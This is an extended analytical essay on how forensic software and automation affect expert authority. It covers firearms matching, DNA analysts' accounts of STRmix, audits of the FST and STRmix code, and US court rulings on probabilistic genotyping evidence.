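Firearms examiners came under pressure in court earlier, and many of them are welcoming new technology. They compare the fine marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) follows more than a century of court decisions on such comparisons. Early judges were sceptical and thought jurors could compare the marks for themselves. Later courts let examiners testify that a bullet came from one particular gun. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen expert evidence for reliability, but rulings on firearms evidence surged more than a decade later, after scientists published critical reports. In 2023 Maryland's highest court held, in Abruquah v. State, that science did not support testimony identifying a specific gun as the source of a bullet.

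The new technology takes two forms. Virtual microscopes show three-dimensional scans of the marks on a screen, and the examiner still decides whether they match. Other programs calculate how similar the marks are. *Automatic Matching of Cartridge Case Impressions* describes a program that scans the impression left on a cartridge case by the breech face, the part of the gun behind the cartridge. The program compares two scans region by region and calculates a similarity score.

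Waters (2026), in *Automating Junk Science*, argues that firearms examination never had a sound scientific basis, and that automation hides this weakness without fixing it while adding new possibilities for mechanical and algorithmic error. She also argues that defendants cannot deal with the problem by challenging the technology one case at a time.

People in firearms forensics mainly cite the practical benefits of 3D scans and algorithms. In Physics Today's *Firearms forensics is becoming more quantitative*, an examiner named Carr said that 3D scans have better resolution and more consistent lighting, and that an algorithm can find similarities faster in cases with many items. Laboratories can also send the scans to defence lawyers without risking the original evidence. In a validation exercise using the equipment, with 56 participants at 15 laboratories, those who had completed their training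 found every true match between cartridge cases and declared no false ones.

Sharing scans answers part of Waters's criticism, because a defence expert could examine the same data as the prosecution's expert. The validation exercise is a weaker answer, because Waters doubts the comparison itself, whichever instrument the examiner uses. The exercise shows that examiners can do on a screen what they did at a microscope, but its tests were designed like ordinary proficiency tests, which may be easier than examining damaged evidence from a crime scene. Robert Thompson, who manages forensic research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Physics Today that 3D images "may not make a big difference in results", which would mean that they won't correct many mistakes.

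A similarity score could be more useful, but only if researchers knew how often two different guns produce a score as high as the one in the case, including guns that a factory made one after another with the same tools. A court could then judge how much a high score means. Otherwise, the score may make an examiner's opinion seem more precise than it is.

Porter's argument that professions adopt numbers when their judgement loses trust fits the contrast between firearms and fingerprint examination reasonably well. Both fields faced scientific criticism, but firearms examiners had already lost important rulings while courts kept admitting fingerprints. The State v. Lee hearing will further test the argument.

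### Machine-learning researchers and the choice of goal

Researchers also exercise judgement when they decide what a program should aim for. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) describes almost two years of fieldwork among machine-learning researchers. An objective function expresses mathematically what a model should achieve. At a meeting in a New York laboratory, a senior researcher told colleagues that "your objective function is subjective", and that the more fully they described their objective, the easier it would be to automate the rest. On that view, automation leaves people to choose the goal and gives their choice more influence, because software pursues it at every later step.

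Moss concludes more broadly that machine learning may threaten the authority of individual judges and doctors while preserving the power of courts and hospitals. The Dutch police are a good example, because neighbourhood officers lost control of their task lists while the force kept control of its patrols.

### What seems to decide the outcome

People tend to gain standing when others need them to explain what a machine has produced. This was true before computers. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues recount that American courts first treated X-rays like photographs, which jurors could read for themselves, and only later let radiologists interpret them. The Dutch intelligence officers gained authority in a similar way, although they understood CAS poorly. They did understand what the police wanted from it, and nobody above them checked the rest.

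Looking after a machine can also raise someone's standing. Waardenburg and colleagues cite a study of a robot that dispensed medicines in hospital pharmacies. Technicians learned to repair it and gained authority, while the assistants whose tasks it took over lost status. Both groups worked beside the same robot, much as Barley's two hospitals used the same technology.

How secure a profession already is affects whether its members can refuse to use an algorithm. Judges could disregard risk scores and keep their jobs. Waardenburg and colleagues also summarise the case of account managers at a telecommunications company who refused to use data scientists' predictions about their customers, because they believed personal relationships were the most important part of the job. They resisted about as firmly as the court professionals did, but their employer could do without them. The conflict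 grew, and the company eventually laid account managers off.

Employers and regulators also decide how easily an expert can ignore a tool. The hospital's radiologists had to look at the AI results but could dismiss them with a click. Dutch patrol officers later had less freedom, because they had to report at the end of a shift whether they had visited the predicted location. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists might question a tool more carefully if they had to explain in writing why they overruled it. That could work, but it might also encourage automation bias, since radiologists could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the tool. Requiring reasons for accepting a result as well would remove that incentive, but it would take more time from doctors who already have less than three minutes per patient.

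Even successful resistance can have unexpected results. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues mention an unpublished study by Galper and Kellogg of doctors who resisted a program meant to shorten hospital stays. The doctors stopped it from guiding their decisions, but it remained in use as a way for managers to monitor them.

These conditions are hard to separate, because secure professions usually also have the power to interpret a tool's output or ignore it. A handful of workplaces, each studied for different reasons, cannot show which condition matters most. DNA analysts explain the software's results to juries, which should strengthen their position. But laboratory protocol can forbid them to set those results aside, and the defence lawyer's job is to attack their explanation.

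## How DNA analysts describe their own part in the result

In court, DNA analysts have to speak for both their own judgement and a program they did not write. To find out how they do this, Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues held video interviews in 2020 with ten analysts at the large urban laboratory, which belongs to a medical examiner's office. Together, the ten had more than 62 years' experience there. The researchers asked about everyday work before the pandemic and typed what they heard, because they were not allowed to record the interviews. They also read ten court opinions on DNA software from 2015 to 2022 and interviewed one defence lawyer who specialises in forensic cases.

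The analysts described the software as only a calculator, but also as something the laboratory could hardly finish a case without. These descriptions seemed to conflict, and they came sometimes from different analysts and sometimes from the same one. The researchers were more interested in the overall account that emerged from the laboratory than in who said what.

### One witness for several people's work

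No analyst at this laboratory follows a case from start to finish. One person examines an item, such as a T-shirt, and swabs it where the police report suggests there may be DNA. Others extract and amplify the DNA and produce the chart of peaks. More experienced analysts interpret the profile and write the report, and a senior colleague reviews it. If the case goes to trial, one of the analysts testifies about all of this work. An analyst may handle three or four cases in a day.

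The defence lawyer saw a way to challenge this. If a witness claims to have verified the results independently, the lawyer can ask whether that witness saw the data before somebody else edited it. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues argue that the software makes such handovers easier to defend, because a likelihood ratio seems authoritative regardless of who handled the file. But nobody can tell from the ratio whether a colleague was right to delete a small peak before running the program.

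Bechky's *Blood, Powder, and Residue* draws on eighteen months of fieldwork in the crime laboratory of a major American city. In an extract published by CrimeReads as *Forget Bones and CSI*, she explains that forensic scientists very rarely testify, but it is what they worry about most. They write each report knowing that a jury may hear it, and think about how they would explain a contaminated sample on the witness stand. Bechky calls this a culture of anticipation. Unlike climate scientists, who can decide whether to talk to journalists, crime laboratory staff cannot choose their audience, because the laboratory exists to serve the courts.

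The habit also appears outside the United States. In *Corinna Kruse on the Social Life of Forensic Evidence*, Gershon describes Kruse's book on Sweden as a story of evidence made in anticipation of court procedures.

Expecting hostile questions probably improves some of the work, since it gives analysts a good reason to keep careful notes. It also affects how they talk. The analyst whose words gave the article its title told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues that they "hammer home" their final say because lawyers raise the right to face one's accuser, and added that they really do have the final say.

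The article numbers its interviewees, which makes it possible to see who gave which account.

| Subject | One account | The other account | Analysts cited for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the software | It is a calculator | Most cases could not be completed without it | 2 |
| Who decides | The analyst has the final say | The output settles disagreements between colleagues | 1 |
| Knowledge of the case | Analysts report only the data | They need police reports to interpret a sample | 2 |

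One analyst appears in two rows, so four of the ten gave both accounts on at least one subject. The other conflicting accounts came from different people, who may have held different opinions.

### A calculator the laboratory cannot do without

Five analysts played down the software. One compared it to a calculator and another to Excel. A third said that analysts could do the calculations by hand, although it would take thousands of hours. The same analyst and one other said that most cases could no longer be completed without STRmix.

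These statements are compatible. An analyst could in principle do the calculation by hand, but if it takes thousands of hours, a laboratory with a backlog of cases cannot do it that way.

The comparison with a calculator is misleading for another reason. Any two working calculators give the same correct answer to the same sum. STRmix and TrueAllele gave very different ratios for the plastic bag in the federal drug case, partly because their developers had made different assumptions. A jury that hears "calculator" may wrongly conclude that only one answer was possible. According to the defence lawyer, analysts reproduce some of STRmix's formulas by hand during training. This can show that they understand the formulas, but not that the model suits a particular faint mixture.

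Before the laboratory adopted the STRmix software, an analyst who thought a suspect's DNA was not in a mixture recorded an exclusion. Now, one analyst explained, the laboratory runs every comparison and uses the likelihood ratio to judge which explanation has more support. Another remembered erring on the side of caution when separating mixtures by hand, and felt more confident with mathematics behind the result.

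Some of these changes come from the laboratory's own policy, although Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues take the changes as evidence that STRmix is much more than a tool. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025) allow laboratories to exclude people by eye, provided they have a procedure for it. At North Carolina's state crime laboratory, the Forensic Biology Section's *Procedure for Analysis and Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026) requires a ratio only for people the analyst cannot exclude. The analysts there use the same program as those in the study but seem to have more say over when its results matter.

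### What having the final say means

One analyst insisted that a conclusion is what "the analyst says", not what STRmix says. That analyst and one other valued STRmix for reducing subjectivity when colleagues disagree, and described its output as an unbiased opinion.

Both accounts make sense if having the final say means having the right to refuse a result. No result leaves this laboratory without an analyst's approval. An analyst can reject a result from STRmix, change something and run the program again, or report that the sample is inconclusive. But for a complex mixture, an analyst who disagrees with the program still needs a result from it, because they cannot replace its answer with their own.

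How neutral STRmix is depends on what the analysts disagree about. If they disagree about which genotypes best fit the peaks, the program can compare far more combinations than they can, and they have good reason to accept its answer. If they disagree about whether a mixture has two contributors or three, its answer may only reflect the number one of them entered, although its diagnostics may reveal a bad fit.

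Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues describe analysts as speaking in the software's name. They call this prosopopoeia, a term they borrow from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for speaking on behalf of something absent, as a politician does for "the nation". They note that analysts said STRmix "likes" more data or was "having a hard time". This is weak evidence, because people talk about cars and printers the same way. The habit matters more when it changes how others respond, as when a colleague who would argue with another analyst accepts a correction from STRmix.

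Analysts can also struggle to explain a program's result in court. The defence lawyer remembered a prosecution witness, normally personable and competent, who was so afraid of misstating a likelihood ratio that she kept answering questions by reading out the same passage of her report. The lawyer blamed the software for drawing so much attention to the wording. But a careful witness has reason to keep to approved wording however the laboratory calculated the number, because people easily mistake a likelihood ratio for the probability that the suspect left the DNA.

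### Repairing a result

Analysts also have to decide what to do when the output looks wrong. The analysts said that they begin by asking whether a result fits the chart and their experience. They then look at the program's diagnostics, which are statistics that should fall within certain ranges. If something seems wrong, they may do any of the following:

- run the program again, or for longer
- reconsider the number of contributors
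- remove a peak that came from dust or an electrical surge
- amplify more of the DNA and produce a new chart

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues call all of these repair, but they affect the evidence very differently. A new chart provides new data. One analyst repeated a test because a peak seemed to have dropped out, and the missing allele appeared. Repeating a test for that reason is ordinary good laboratory work. Removing a dust peak corrects an input, and a longer run gives the program more time to search. Changing the number of contributors is more serious because it changes the hypotheses the program compares.

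One analyst's change to the proportions of a two-person mixture is harder to classify. After STRmix missed the major contributor, the analyst talked to a supervisor and consulted the manual, then changed the proportions from 50-50 to 90-10 to match how the mixture looked.

It is unclear what the analyst changed. The published quotation describes 50-50 as a starting point only in words that the researchers added in square brackets. A different starting point should not affect the result if the run is long enough. But SWGDAM also lists "mixture ratio priors" among the settings an analyst may adjust before a new run. A prior is an assumption about which proportions are likely, and it can change the final answer because the program combines it with the peaks throughout the calculation.

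To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two proportions are possible, 90-10 and 50-50, and that an analyst's prior makes 90-10 ten times as probable as 50-50.

| How well the peaks fit 90-10 | Probability of 90-10 without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times better than 50-50 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Equally well | 50% | 91% |

The prior makes almost no difference when the chart is clear, but it largely determines the result when the chart is ambiguous. If the mixture was as clear as the analyst remembered, changing the setting probably did no harm, whichever setting it was. The change would not automatically have helped the prosecution either, because a more definite profile for the major contributor raises the likelihood ratio for a suspect who matches it and lowers the ratio for one who does not.

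### Why the analyst did not overrule the program

The analyst could already see the answer but spent time getting STRmix to produce the same result, explaining that the protocol did not allow mixtures to be separated by hand. When the researchers asked why people bother with such repairs, one analyst replied that they were not in charge and did not know.

A more senior analyst knew that the laboratory used to report only whether a person was included in a mixture or excluded from it. Around 2012 the FBI's guidelines changed, and it became best practice to support any comparison with a statistic. Without one, the laboratory would have had to call the mixture inconclusive. An analyst who dismissed STRmix's output would therefore have had no conclusion to report, however obvious the chart looked.

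By this account, the national guidelines required a statistic but did not say that it had to come from STRmix. Where one person clearly left most of the DNA, an analyst can often work out that person's profile and calculate by hand how rare it is. This laboratory's protocol ruled that out, so the analyst had to use STRmix to get the number.

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues suggest that the laboratory also has an interest in making the analyst and the program agree, because if they openly disagreed, a defence lawyer could ask about the human choices behind both. This is plausible in a workplace that prepares for cross-examination, but no analyst they quote gives it as the reason for repairing a result. The analysts referred to rules and to whether the output made sense.

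Checking the output is also part of the analyst's job. SWGDAM tells laboratories to check that results fit the analyst's expectations for the sample, and to have a policy for when they do not. North Carolina's Forensic Biology Section expects analysts to confirm that results are "intuitive". An analyst who accepted every ratio without checking it would be a better example of automation bias than the one who changed the proportions.

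However, analysts investigate results that look wrong, so a mistaken result that looks right gets less attention. Adjusting the program also makes its agreement with the analyst less informative. If an analyst sees a major contributor, adjusts STRmix until its output shows one, and then cites STRmix in court as confirmation, that confirmation is not independent of the analyst's opinion. The likelihood ratio still adds information about how rare the profile is, but much less about whether the analyst read the mixture correctly.

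The timing of a repair matters too. In North Carolina, the program normally separates a mixture before the analyst compares it with a suspect, and nobody can change the settings of that run during the comparison, but an analyst could still start a new run afterwards. The SWGDAM guidelines describe a situation that might lead to one, in which every locus but one supports the suspect's presence, the remaining locus strongly opposes it, and the suspect does not otherwise appear to be excluded. The guidelines suggest that the analyst may have assumed the wrong number of contributors. That may well be correct, but by then the analyst knows whose profile is involved, and the result that prompts the recheck is the one that favours the suspect.

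A record of the earlier runs would let someone else judge the repair. SWGDAM recommends that laboratories have a policy on which records to keep after repeated runs, but does not tell them to keep everything. North Carolina's rule is stricter about settings. An analyst needs the technical leader's written permission to change a default, and the change must appear in the program's report, where a defence expert could at least see it.

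### Data, context and the edge of the job

The analysts also described limits to what they would testify about. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this kind of limit-setting "boundary work", which means drawing a line between what belongs to one's expertise and what does not, to protect one's standing. Gieryn wrote about scientists who separated science from other pursuits, which helped them gain authority and careers, deny both to "pseudoscientists" and keep politicians from interfering in research.

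DNA analysts separate the data they analyze from the context of the case. One told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues that analysts do not care whether a sample matches John Doe. Another tried never to learn anything about the case. A third was willing to say that a person who never touched a gun is unlikely to be the main source of the DNA on it, but mostly avoided such questions. They said it is for the jury to decide what the DNA means for the defendant's guilt. The scientists Gieryn described mainly used boundaries to claim authority, whereas these analysts give up some of theirs, which makes the rest easier to defend.

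*The Bayesian approach to forensic evidence* (Kruse, 2013) reports fieldwork between 2008 and 2010 at Sweden's national forensic laboratory. Its scientists distinguished their results from evidence, which they regarded as the court's business. If a glass fragment from a suspect's clothes matched a broken window, they reported how strongly the match supported the claim that the fragment came from that window, but they would not say that it did. When lawyers pressed them about what had happened at the scene, one scientist's answer was "that's not for us to say".

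Kruse concludes that the scientists were not merely shifting responsibility to the court. A court hears all the evidence, while the laboratory may know little beyond the traces it examined, and other facts can greatly weaken even a strong result. Dividing responsibility this way also lets scientists report weak results. A finding that is 90 times more probable under one explanation than under the other can be useful to a court, but scientists might leave it out if they had to declare what happened.

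Judges and prosecutors do not always interpret results as the scientists intend. A Swedish judge told Kruse that once somebody's DNA had turned up at a scene, the court normally treated its presence as proven and moved on to how it got there. The scientists had deliberately left the court to decide whether the DNA was that person's. Prosecutors and judges also tended to assume that something had gone wrong with any result below the top grade of +4, when the laboratory meant only that the result gave less support.

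Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues argue that software makes this boundary harder to maintain. An analyst can leave the question of guilt to the jury but has to explain how the laboratory arrived at its ratio, because the ratio is what the analyst came to present. Analysts could explain each assumption when they calculated ratios by hand, but some of the assumptions are now in code that they did not write and may never have seen. One analyst complained that lawyers try to make them look like technicians because they no longer do the calculations themselves.

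The Swedish scientists relied heavily on personal judgement too, but they could explain it. Two of them worked on each case independently and had to resolve any difference. Specialists in different fields also met to compare how they graded difficult cases. One of them warned Kruse that people who calibrate against one another will naturally agree, which does not make them right. Still, a scientist who was asked in court to explain a grade had taken part in the reasoning behind it. An analyst with a STRmix result can explain the inputs and the checks, but has to rely on the developers for much of the rest.

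The line between data and context is also less clear in the laboratory than in court. Analysts use police reports to interpret samples, for example when estimating how many people contributed DNA. The analyst who did not care about John Doe also admitted that context matters to some degree, and that working without it would sometimes take forever.

An analyst can use some kinds of context and still be impartial about the suspect. SWGDAM tells laboratories to choose the number of contributors without considering the suspect's profile, but it allows them to assume that a sample includes someone whose DNA would reasonably be there, such as the wearer of a shirt. An analyst can make that assumption by knowing whose shirt it was, without knowing anything about the suspect.

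The same police report may also say who owned the shirt and that the suspect confessed. Analysts complained that these reports were often incomplete or biased. One also mentioned occasional pressure from prosecutors over the wording of testimony, and another said that analysts implicitly learn to see the defence as their "nemesis". A laboratory could ask someone outside the case to pass on only the facts that the analyst needs, because it cannot tell whether analysts have managed to ignore what they have already read.

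### Two readings of the interviews

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues think the conflicting accounts come from the analysts' position in court. The campaign for objectivity portrayed analysts' judgement as biased, so they now need the program's support. They also need to show that they control the program, because they cannot fully explain some choices built into it. The researchers conclude that software has extended what analysts can testify about but made their authority less stable.

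On the reading most favourable to the analysts, they were describing an ordinary division of labour. A radiologist needs a scanner to see inside a patient, but nobody finds it contradictory when the radiologist claims the diagnosis. Official documents combine the same claims. SWGDAM states that the software does not change the steps forensic scientists have followed for decades, and also that it makes complex analyses possible. North Carolina's Forensic Biology Section calls interpretation a matter of "professional judgment and expertise" and, in the next paragraph, credits STRmix with standardising it. Laboratories write such documents knowing that lawyers may read them, so the documents do not rule out the researchers' explanation, but they do suggest that the analysts were repeating their profession's normal view rather than improvising a defence.

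The favourable reading explains most of what the analysts said about calculators and final decisions. It is weaker on repair, because a radiologist does not adjust the scanner until it shows the expected tumour and then cite the image as independent support. It is also little help to an analyst when a lawyer asks about an assumption in the code. The researchers have identified a real difficulty on those two points, though "contradictory" is too strong a word for much of what they heard.

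The ten interviews show that analysts give these accounts and that one person can give both, but not how common the accounts are elsewhere, particularly as this laboratory was among the leaders in adopting the software. The researchers relied on what analysts told them about their work, so the study cannot establish how often analysts repair results or whether the repaired results were more accurate. The interviews were not recorded, so the exact wording of the quotations is uncertain. The article attributes some quotations to two interviewees, including the one about most cases needing STRmix. The defence lawyer challenges analysts for a living and is a good source on how lawyers do it, but one lawyer's account cannot establish how often witnesses freeze.

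The claim that software made analysts' authority less stable is the hardest to support, because it describes a change over time and the interviews took place only afterwards. Lawyers challenged DNA analysts fiercely in the early 1990s, long before STRmix existed. A better test would be to compare transcripts of one laboratory's testimony from before and after it adopted the software, to see whether lawyers now question analysts' expertise more often or have only changed what they ask about.

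## What auditors and courts found when they examined the software

Cross-examination can establish that an analyst didn't write the program, but someone has to inspect the program to find out whether it contains mistakes. Outsiders have read the code of only a few forensic programs, usually because a judge ordered it or a defence team negotiated access.

### Dropped loci and miscodes

The most damaging inspection was of FST, which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. The office tried to keep the source code from the defence, but a federal judge refused to block the subpoena. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who consults on forensic cases, then found an undisclosed step. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling on access to TrueAllele's code, summarises the finding. If the allele frequencies at a locus added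 up to more than 0.97, FST left that locus out of the likelihood ratio without notifying the analyst. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials mentioned this step.

Because FST multiplied the ratios from separate loci, leaving one out could move the total either way. The total came out ten times too high if the missing locus had a ratio of 0.1, and ten times too low if it had a ratio of 10. FST would therefore have overestimated the likelihood of guilt, as the judges wrote that it did, only where the missing loci counted against the suspect's presence. Analysts had no way of knowing which cases those were. The medical examiner's office had validated FST, but the code its analysts used no longer followed the method the office had tested. After the code became public, the office announced that it would phase out FST.

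STRmix has had faults too, and the two sides disagree about what those faults prove. In 2015 an Australian newspaper reported that a coding error had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, and that 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. In one passage, the New Jersey Appellate Division credited the discovery to independent analysts who had reviewed the source code, but in another it accepted that testing had found STRmix's errors first.

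Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a reply. Its developers wrote that laboratory analysts had noticed the Queensland fault while using the program, that the changes to the ratios were minor, and that the laboratory had amended all 24 statements before the cases were heard. Some of the reissued ratios were identical to the old ones because Australian laboratories cap reported ratios at 100 billion. The reply also gives the origin of all 14 faults then known in released versions of STRmix.

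| How the fault came to light | Faults |
|---|---|
| Users noticed an odd result | 2 |
| Developers noticed an odd result | 1 |
| A user recalculated intermediate results | 3 |
| Developers recalculated intermediate results | 8 |
| Outsiders reviewed the code | 0 |

STRmix's developers add that outsiders had inspected the code three times by then and missed faults in it. This is good evidence that reading code is an unreliable way to find mistakes. But ordinary testing also missed the Queensland fault, which had been in STRmix since 2012, for nearly three years of casework.

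A defence lawyer told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues about a code change with a far larger effect, of 10 to 15 orders of magnitude, which the company said was a modelling decision and not a bug. The distinction matters because a reviewer looks for places where the code departs from what its developers intended, and code that implements a poor model exactly as intended can still produce a misleading ratio. Nothing on record for STRmix comes close to the figure the lawyer remembered. However, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, 2025) cites STRmix's co-developer Buckleton as writing that changes to its code have moved ratios by more than a factor of ten.

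### Testing the answers or checking the code

Developers and prosecutors defend the programs by citing validation, which tests whether a system gives good results on known samples. Critics also want independent verification, which tests whether the code does what its specification says. The two sides argued this point in the case of Paul Caneiro, whom New Jersey prosecutors charged with murdering four people in 2018. Two laboratories had used STRmix on the evidence. The public defenders' document is their closing brief, and *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) is the closing brief from the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office.

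The prosecutors' best argument is that a program works if it keeps giving the right answer, however its developers wrote it. By November 2024, 89 American laboratory systems had tested STRmix on samples of known origin before using it. Buckleton testified to more than 9 billion comparisons between a mixture and someone who had not contributed to it. When the judge asked whether any of the 15 faults known by then had caused a person to be wrongly included, Buckleton said he knew of no false inclusion "of a large nature".

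The prosecutors also described how Michael Coble, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran a test mixture from 2013 through STRmix. Many laboratories had wrongly included a person who was not in the mixture, but STRmix gave that person a ratio of zero. Coble later ran test mixtures through the rival program EuroForMix and found errors, which its developers corrected.

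Tests on samples whose contributors are known can show whether a program's ratios are generally too large. If the model is right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. This is because every such result is at least 1,000 times more probable for a contributor than for a non-contributor. The probabilities of these results add up to at most 1 for a contributor, so they add up to at most 1/1,000 for a non-contributor. A program that gave non-contributors such ratios one time in 50 would be wrong, even if its code were well written.

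That check works on large numbers of samples. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender replied that it is often impossible to tell whether the program worked as designed in a particular case, because there is no one true likelihood ratio to compare with its answer. Suppose a fault turns a ratio of a million into a billion for someone who did contribute DNA. A validation study would count both ratios as correct, but a court might treat them differently.

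Rare faults are also easy to miss. When STRmix's developers searched more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand for the error reported from Queensland, they found 22 instances, or about one in 900. If test samples triggered the fault as often as casework did, a laboratory that tested 100 mixtures would have had about a 10% chance of encountering it. For the 2,825 mixtures in the 31-laboratory validation exercise, the chance would have been about 95%. Even then, the fault would have been detected only if somebody recognised the affected result as wrong.

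The public defenders therefore wanted engineers to write detailed requirements for STRmix and independent testers to check the code against them. They argued that neither tests on known samples nor a review by a defendant's own expert could replace this process. One of their witnesses, the computer scientist Mats Heimdahl, testified that most problems in systems where failure is dangerous come from badly chosen requirements rather than bugs.

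In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) rejected this argument and admitted the STRmix evidence. The judge found that anyone can check an STRmix result because the program writes out every step of its calculation. A criminologist at California's justice department had found three coding errors by working through those steps by hand. This strongly counters the claim that nobody can tell whether STRmix worked as designed, although few defendants could afford to have someone repeat the work.

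Lemieux went too far, though, in writing that verification has nothing to do with whether a program functions reliably. FST had passed validation, and someone found the undisclosed step only by comparing the code with the published method. In 2016 the US president's council of scientific advisers had recommended that independent groups evaluate both whether such methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly.

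When Lemieux asked about STRmix's biggest flaw, Buckleton named its documentation. Outside verification is difficult partly because it is hard to find anyone to do it. According to the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office, Buckleton said that the developers would welcome it, but that NIST, the obvious choice, had declined. If the developers paid another organisation, critics would say that it was not independent. The defence suggested that they hire Paul Martin, one of its own experts, which would at least have answered the suspicion that they would pick a friendly reviewer.

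Butler and colleagues kept a warning in the final version of their NIST review, published in December 2024, that too little data is publicly available for an external and independent assessment of these programs. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on TrueAllele, Judge Bove acknowledged the warning but wrote that the law has never required such an assessment to establish reliability.

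The 9 billion comparisons don't contradict the warning, because Buckleton had published only a little over 100 million of them, roughly 1%. Lemieux noted that journals have little interest in a validation study of each new version, and that a published article contains only part of the data behind it. Developers also wrote most of the articles. Buckleton and two close colleagues co-wrote 95 of the more than 100 on STRmix. The government's expert in Anderson's case helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed validation studies offered for TrueAllele.

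Judges disagree about how much this matters. Lemieux considered data from individual laboratories independent, because the analysts are salaried employees with nothing to gain if STRmix succeeds. The New Jersey Appellate Division thought that law enforcement agencies have an interest in continuing to use such programs. An analyst may not care which program the laboratory uses, but a laboratory that has reported thousands of results from one program has a lot to lose if that program turns out to have a serious fault.

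### Whose acceptance counts

Before a trial, a judge may hold an admissibility hearing to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. American courts mainly use two tests, each named after a case. Under *Frye*, the judge asks whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Under *Daubert*, the judge weighs general acceptance alongside whether the method can be tested, how often it errs, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether standards govern its use. Because both tests consider general acceptance, the judge must decide which scientists' views count.

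Forensic geneticists largely accept probabilistic genotyping, but the computer scientists who testify for the defence usually do not accept that the programs have met the standards of computer science. A judge who consults only the geneticists will therefore find much less disagreement than one who also consults the computer scientists.

The New Jersey Appellate Division included computer scientists among the experts whose acceptance of TrueAllele mattered. The judges reasoned that the software combines several disciplines, each with its own way of establishing that something works. Geneticists might accept the mathematics without knowing whether the code carries it out.

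Bove left computer scientists out of the relevant community, relying on earlier rulings that had defined it as people who do forensic identification. Nearly all scientists now use software, and Bove saw no principle that would limit software engineers' involvement once a court had let them in.

That worry is reasonable for software in general, but there is an obvious line between software that produces the conclusion an expert presents, as TrueAllele does, and software that does not affect it, such as a laboratory's word processor. Geneticists are not trained to judge whether TrueAllele's code is correct.

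In Caneiro's case, Lemieux counted both fields as relevant but held STRmix to only some of the engineers' standards. The defence wanted the judge to treat STRmix as a safety-critical system, a category that includes aircraft controls, and to apply the strictest level of IEEE 1012, a voluntary engineering standard. Adams testified that losing one's liberty through a wrongful conviction could be considered equivalent to losing one's life. Buckleton was willing to treat STRmix as safety-critical, but not at the strictest level.

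Lemieux refused because a failed brake causes a crash immediately, whereas an STRmix result cannot convict anyone until lawyers have questioned it and a jury has weighed it. This is true, but those safeguards are least useful against the faults that engineers worry about. A lawyer can ask why an analyst assumed three contributors, but neither the lawyer nor the jury can tell from a ratio of 40 million that it should have been 4 million.

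### How the rulings went

Judges have reached different conclusions about these programs, but they were often answering different questions.

| Case | What the court did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collins, New York, 2015 | Excluded FST results | Scientists did not generally accept the method |
| Hillary, New York, 2016 | Excluded an STRmix result | The state laboratory had not validated the program |
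| Gissantaner, federal, 2019 | Excluded an STRmix result; an appeals court reversed this in 2021 | The appeals court found STRmix tested, accurate and widely accepted |
| Pickett, New Jersey, 2021 | Ordered access to TrueAllele's code | The defence needed it to challenge the program |
| Rochat, New Jersey, 2022 | Rejected FST results | Prosecutors had not shown general acceptance |
| Ortiz, federal, 2024 | Excluded an STRmix result | The sample may have held DNA from six people |
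| Caneiro, New Jersey, 2025 | Admitted STRmix results | Extensive testing on known samples |
| Anderson, federal, 2026 | Admitted a TrueAllele result and refused access to the code | The defence could test the program without it |

The appeals court in Gissantaner's case wrote that the question was whether anyone could assess STRmix for reliability, not whether it was always right. The judges noted that false inclusions tend to come with low likelihood ratios, so a ratio of 100 deserves much less trust than one of a million. Several later judges, including Bove and Lemieux, relied heavily on this ruling.

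Corey Pickett's appeal was about what the defence could examine before the judge ruled on TrueAllele's reliability. Police said they had watched Pickett and another man fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. The New Jersey Appellate Division treated this estimate as proof that the offer was inadequate, and required the company to hand over the code under a court order protecting its secrets.

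Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecution asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had relied on incorrect information. The complaint had some merit about STRmix, because the judges had given two accounts of how its errors came to light, but it did not affect Adams's findings on FST.

Defence experts gained access to more code in the following years but have not made another discovery like the one in FST. In a federal case in Pennsylvania, United States v. Ellis, experts reviewed TrueAllele's code under a protective order, and the case ended in a guilty plea. In Caneiro's case, Adams and Martin both examined STRmix. The defence conceded that they found no bugs in either version, and Martin called the code "quite good".

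Neither review was a thorough search. Adams had three days and could not run the code one step at a time, a problem he reported in writing only eight months later. Martin wanted only a general impression of the code's quality and was not looking for bugs. Lemieux criticised the defence for not trying harder, but recognised that passing such a review does not prove a program reliable. Experts may also be wary of discussing what they see. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, a lawyer for STRmix threatened to sue over confidential information after Adams testified in another case about an earlier review. The matter ended without a lawsuit.

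### TrueAllele in the Third Circuit

Hunter Anderson's appeal let the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rule on both reliability and access. Police had found a gun in a bag that also contained Anderson's identification. The state police laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included Anderson's. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his DNA being included.

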